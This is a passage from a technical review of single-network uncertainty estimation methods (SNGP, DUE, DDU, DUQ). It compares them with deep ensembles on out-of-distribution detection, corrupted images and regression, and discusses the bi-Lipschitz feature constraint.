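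The approximation gets worse as the training set grows. SNGP learns D weights per class, with D = 1,024 in Liu and colleagues' image experiments, and every example helps to determine them. Once the data determine all the weights, the variance is small everywhere, including regions with no data. For a rough calculation, take squared error, which gives every example a weight of 1 in the sum, and let τ = 1. If the training features cover all D directions evenly, the variance at any input is about

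$$\frac{1}{1+N/D}$$

for N examples. That is 0.51 for 1,000 examples and 0.001 for a million, no matter how far the input is from the data. Real features cover the directions unevenly, so the decline will be slower in some regions.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a one-dimensional regression problem with no data between −3 and 3. SNGP's uncertainty interval was wide in this gap with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow as in the regions with data. An exact GP with a bell-shaped kernel avoids this because it corresponds to infinitely many features, which no finite data set can determine completely.

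### Inducing points and fitted densities

DUE approximates the GP with inducing points, a small set of artificial points in feature space that summarise the training data. With a single inducing point z and a prior variance of 1, the variance at x is

$$v(x)=1-k(x,z)^2\,(1-s) ,$$

where k is the kernel and s is the remaining variance at z. More data can push s towards zero, but far from z the kernel vanishes and the variance returns to 1 however many examples there are. In the experiment with the gap, DUE's interval was about as wide with a million points as with 1,000. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, probably because the features form one cluster per class.

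Liu and colleagues found a different fault in a GP with inducing points. Far from the data, its mean prediction depended on where the inducing points were instead of returning to zero. They think a more modern version may fix this. They also consider such methods too computationally demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet, which SNGP can handle.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) leaves the softmax layer in place. After training with spectral normalisation, it fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors and computes the density

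$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c) ,$$

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of their features. A low density marks an input as unfamiliar, while the softmax entropy measures ambiguity between the classes. Two standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian, the logarithm of the density is 2 below its peak, and at ten it is 50 below. A GP's variance would hardly change over that range, since it is already near its maximum at two length scales. But DDU does not correct the prediction itself, so the softmax can still give an unfamiliar image 99.9% confidence. The user has to check the density as well.

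### Results against ensembles

Three of the papers trained the same kind of residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested how well its uncertainty distinguished images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the AUROC.

| Method | DUE paper | DDU paper | SNGP paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| DUQ | 0.940 | 0.937 | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.960 |
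| DUE | 0.958 | – | – |
| DDU | – | 0.979 | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.947 |

Each paper's own method scores highest among the single networks in its column. The ensemble's score ranges from 0.947 to 0.977, though the lowest comes from the largest ensemble, which has ten members instead of five. Differences between the papers in training details and in how they score uncertainty seem to matter about as much as the choice of method. SNGP's score rose from 0.960 to 0.984 when Liu and colleagues changed only the uncertainty score. It is fair to conclude that one distance-aware network can match an ensemble on this task.

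The ensemble's disagreement, measured by mutual information, also worked in the DDU paper. It scored 0.972, nearly as high as total entropy. But on ImageNet-200, Xia and Bouganis found that mutual information did worse than a single network's entropy.

Liu and colleagues also tested their design on text and DNA, and tested its two parts separately. For text, they used BERT, a transformer, on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot, some of which fall outside the 150 services it supports. In the DNA task, the unfamiliar inputs are sequences from classes of bacteria discovered after those in the training data.

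| Trained on, unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | Spectral normalisation only | GP layer only | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| CLINC, other requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
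| Bacteria, newer classes | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

SNGP matched or beat the ensemble in every row except the one where the unfamiliar photographs most resemble the training set. The ensemble was more accurate on both ImageNet (77.9% vs. 76.1% for SNGP) and corrupted ImageNet photographs (44.9% vs. 41.1%).

The two approaches also work well together. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 15.3 percentage points for an ordinary network, 9.2 for an ensemble, 9.9 for SNGP, and 4.2 for an ensemble of SNGP networks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to distance awareness, which improves each member's uncertainty estimates before the predictions are averaged.

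DUE also did well in regression. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used about 750 records from an infant health programme to predict how much each child would benefit from a treatment, and passed the 10% most uncertain cases to an expert. DUE's error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they passed on cases at random. For an ensemble of five networks, the error was 0.76, compared with 1.14 at random. In a harder version, where the researchers made the test data less like the training data and passed on half the cases, the reductions were closer, at 36% for DUE and 32% for the ensemble.

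### How much the constraint contributes

The strongest apparent evidence for bi-Lipschitz extractors comes from the DUE paper. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two earlier GP methods, SV-DKL and GPDNN, on CIFAR-10 with and without the bi-Lipschitz constraint. With it, AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.498, no better than chance, to 0.959 for SV-DKL, and from 0.876 to 0.958 for GPDNN. Accuracy rose by only about two percentage points.

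However, the unconstrained extractor was VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, while the constrained one was a wide residual network with spectral normalisation. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the normalisation. The same is true of a test in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and tested them on images of clothing. Feature density distinguished the digits from the clothing with a residual network with spectral normalisation, but not with VGG-16 or LeNet.

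Liu and colleagues kept the architecture fixed. In their image experiments, the GP layer alone did about as well as full SNGP, so spectral normalisation added little to a residual network. Spectral normalisation did help on the CLINC and bacteria datasets. It also helped on the half-moons data, where the GP layer alone left uncertainty strongly tied to the decision boundary, even with twelve residual layers.

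Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, reached a similar conclusion for images. They tested DUE and a density-based method with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with the full bi-Lipschitz constraint. The full constraint reduced collapse, but most of the reduction came from the residual connections. The full constraint also improved the detection of unfamiliar images on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or tissue images. The large gains in the DUE paper therefore probably came more from residual connections than from the limit on the weights.

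Better features had a larger effect. With DUE on CIFAR-100, pretraining the extractor on ImageNet raised the average detection score over five unfamiliar data sets from 80.0 to 90.2 out of 100. Pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100 lowered it to 72.4. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's finding that training on more classes gives a network more informative features. However, after ImageNet pretraining, some of the "unfamiliar" images may resemble images the extractor has already seen.

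### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

A bi-Lipschitz extractor preserves a distance chosen by its designer, usually the Euclidean distance between pixel values for images. Adding 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by 5.5 units but changes only its brightness. Changing every value in an 8-by-8 patch by 0.3 moves the image by only 4.2 units but could replace a car's wheel with something else. Postels and colleagues argue that such distances mean little for images. They suggest this is why a stronger constraint did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates in their tests of distance-preserving methods. With DUQ, a stronger constraint was associated with worse estimates.

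Van Amersfoort and colleagues raised a related problem themselves. In the two-coordinate example, the label depends only on x₁, and the data are not enough to determine whether the input (1, 100) deserves a warning. If x₂ is a blood test result, an extreme value is probably important, so sensitivity to x₂ is useful. If x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it, because sensitivity to it only makes classification harder.

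Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, tested them on coloured ones, and found that the bi-Lipschitz constraint made the networks less accurate. They think this happened because the constraint forces the features to encode colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit.

Liu and colleagues reply that preserving pixel distance still preserves distance in meaning to some extent. Suppose the distance in meaning between two inputs is ρ times their surface distance. Dividing the bi-Lipschitz factors by ρ then bounds the distance between their features in terms of their distance in meaning, with L₁/ρ as the lower factor. So as long as ρ is finite, inputs with different meanings cannot have identical features. But ρ varies from pair to pair and can be very large, for example when adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. If L₁ is 0.1 and ρ is 100, the lower factor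 is only 0.001. This argument is therefore a weak defence of the method, and the experimental results on text and DNA are a better one.

Data augmentation can also teach the network which differences matter. The network trains on altered copies of each image with the same label, so it learns to disregard those alterations. With a popular form of augmentation, SNGP's AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.846 to 0.870. Augmentation requires someone to know in advance which changes are harmless, and it is most reliable for inputs close to the augmented examples.

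### Gradual changes and wrong predictions

The tests so far mostly use inputs from another data set. In use, inputs often change gradually, for example as fog thickens, and users need to know when the predictions stop being reliable. Postels and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated wrong predictions from correct ones. They did the same for networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs and a driving simulator in which the light faded and the rain grew heavier. The table shows AUROC.

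| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street photographs | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

The ensemble did better than every distance-aware method in all four tests. SNGP came closest. Postels and colleagues describe it as the only single-network method that consistently beat ordinary entropy, though it scored 0.001 lower than entropy in the simulator. DDU was the worst in every test, and its density was slightly worse than chance in the simulator.

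Feature density does not depend on the prediction. A slightly blurred car may have unusual features but still be easy to recognise, and an ambiguous animal may have ordinary features but get the wrong label. SNGP did better because its uncertainty comes from its predicted probabilities.

This is partly a mismatch between the method and the test. DDU uses density to detect unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy to detect ambiguous ones, but the test used only density. A user deciding whether to trust a prediction still needs a way to combine the two. The test also measures ranking rather than calibration. SNGP was calibrated about as well as an ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and clearly better on corrupted CIFAR-100.

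### Transformers and recent uses

Transformers also have residual connections, and SNGP's results on CLINC show that the approach can work with transformers. The formal guarantee is harder to obtain because attention multiplies activations by one another, so limiting the weight matrices does not by itself limit how fast a block's output can change. Charpentier and colleagues also used DUE with Swin, a transformer for images. Its detection score on CIFAR-100 was 89.9 out of 100, about the same as the 90.2 of a residual network of similar size, and Swin was more accurate.

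*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models for satellite images. It added an inducing-point Gaussian process (GP) as an output layer and compared the GP's confidence with its accuracy as simulated cloud grew heavier. Under heavy cloud, the GP roughly halved overconfidence at similar accuracy. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, left one model's calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400. An ensemble of output layers helped somewhat but left a large error. No method in the study fully restored calibration.

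Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the constraint for a different purpose, mainly to prevent overfitting. In *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, they place a small residual network with spectral normalisation in front of a GP that predicts many related quantities at once, including more than 10,000 outputs in a climate model. The model predicted more accurately than earlier GPs of this kind, but this result doesn't show whether it can detect unfamiliar inputs.

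DUQ and DDU are also still used as standard methods. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes DDU as much easier to implement than DUQ. Gillis and Trappenberg place DUQ, DUE and DDU in the top group for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods need much less computation than a deep ensemble, which Gillis and Trappenberg still rate higher overall.
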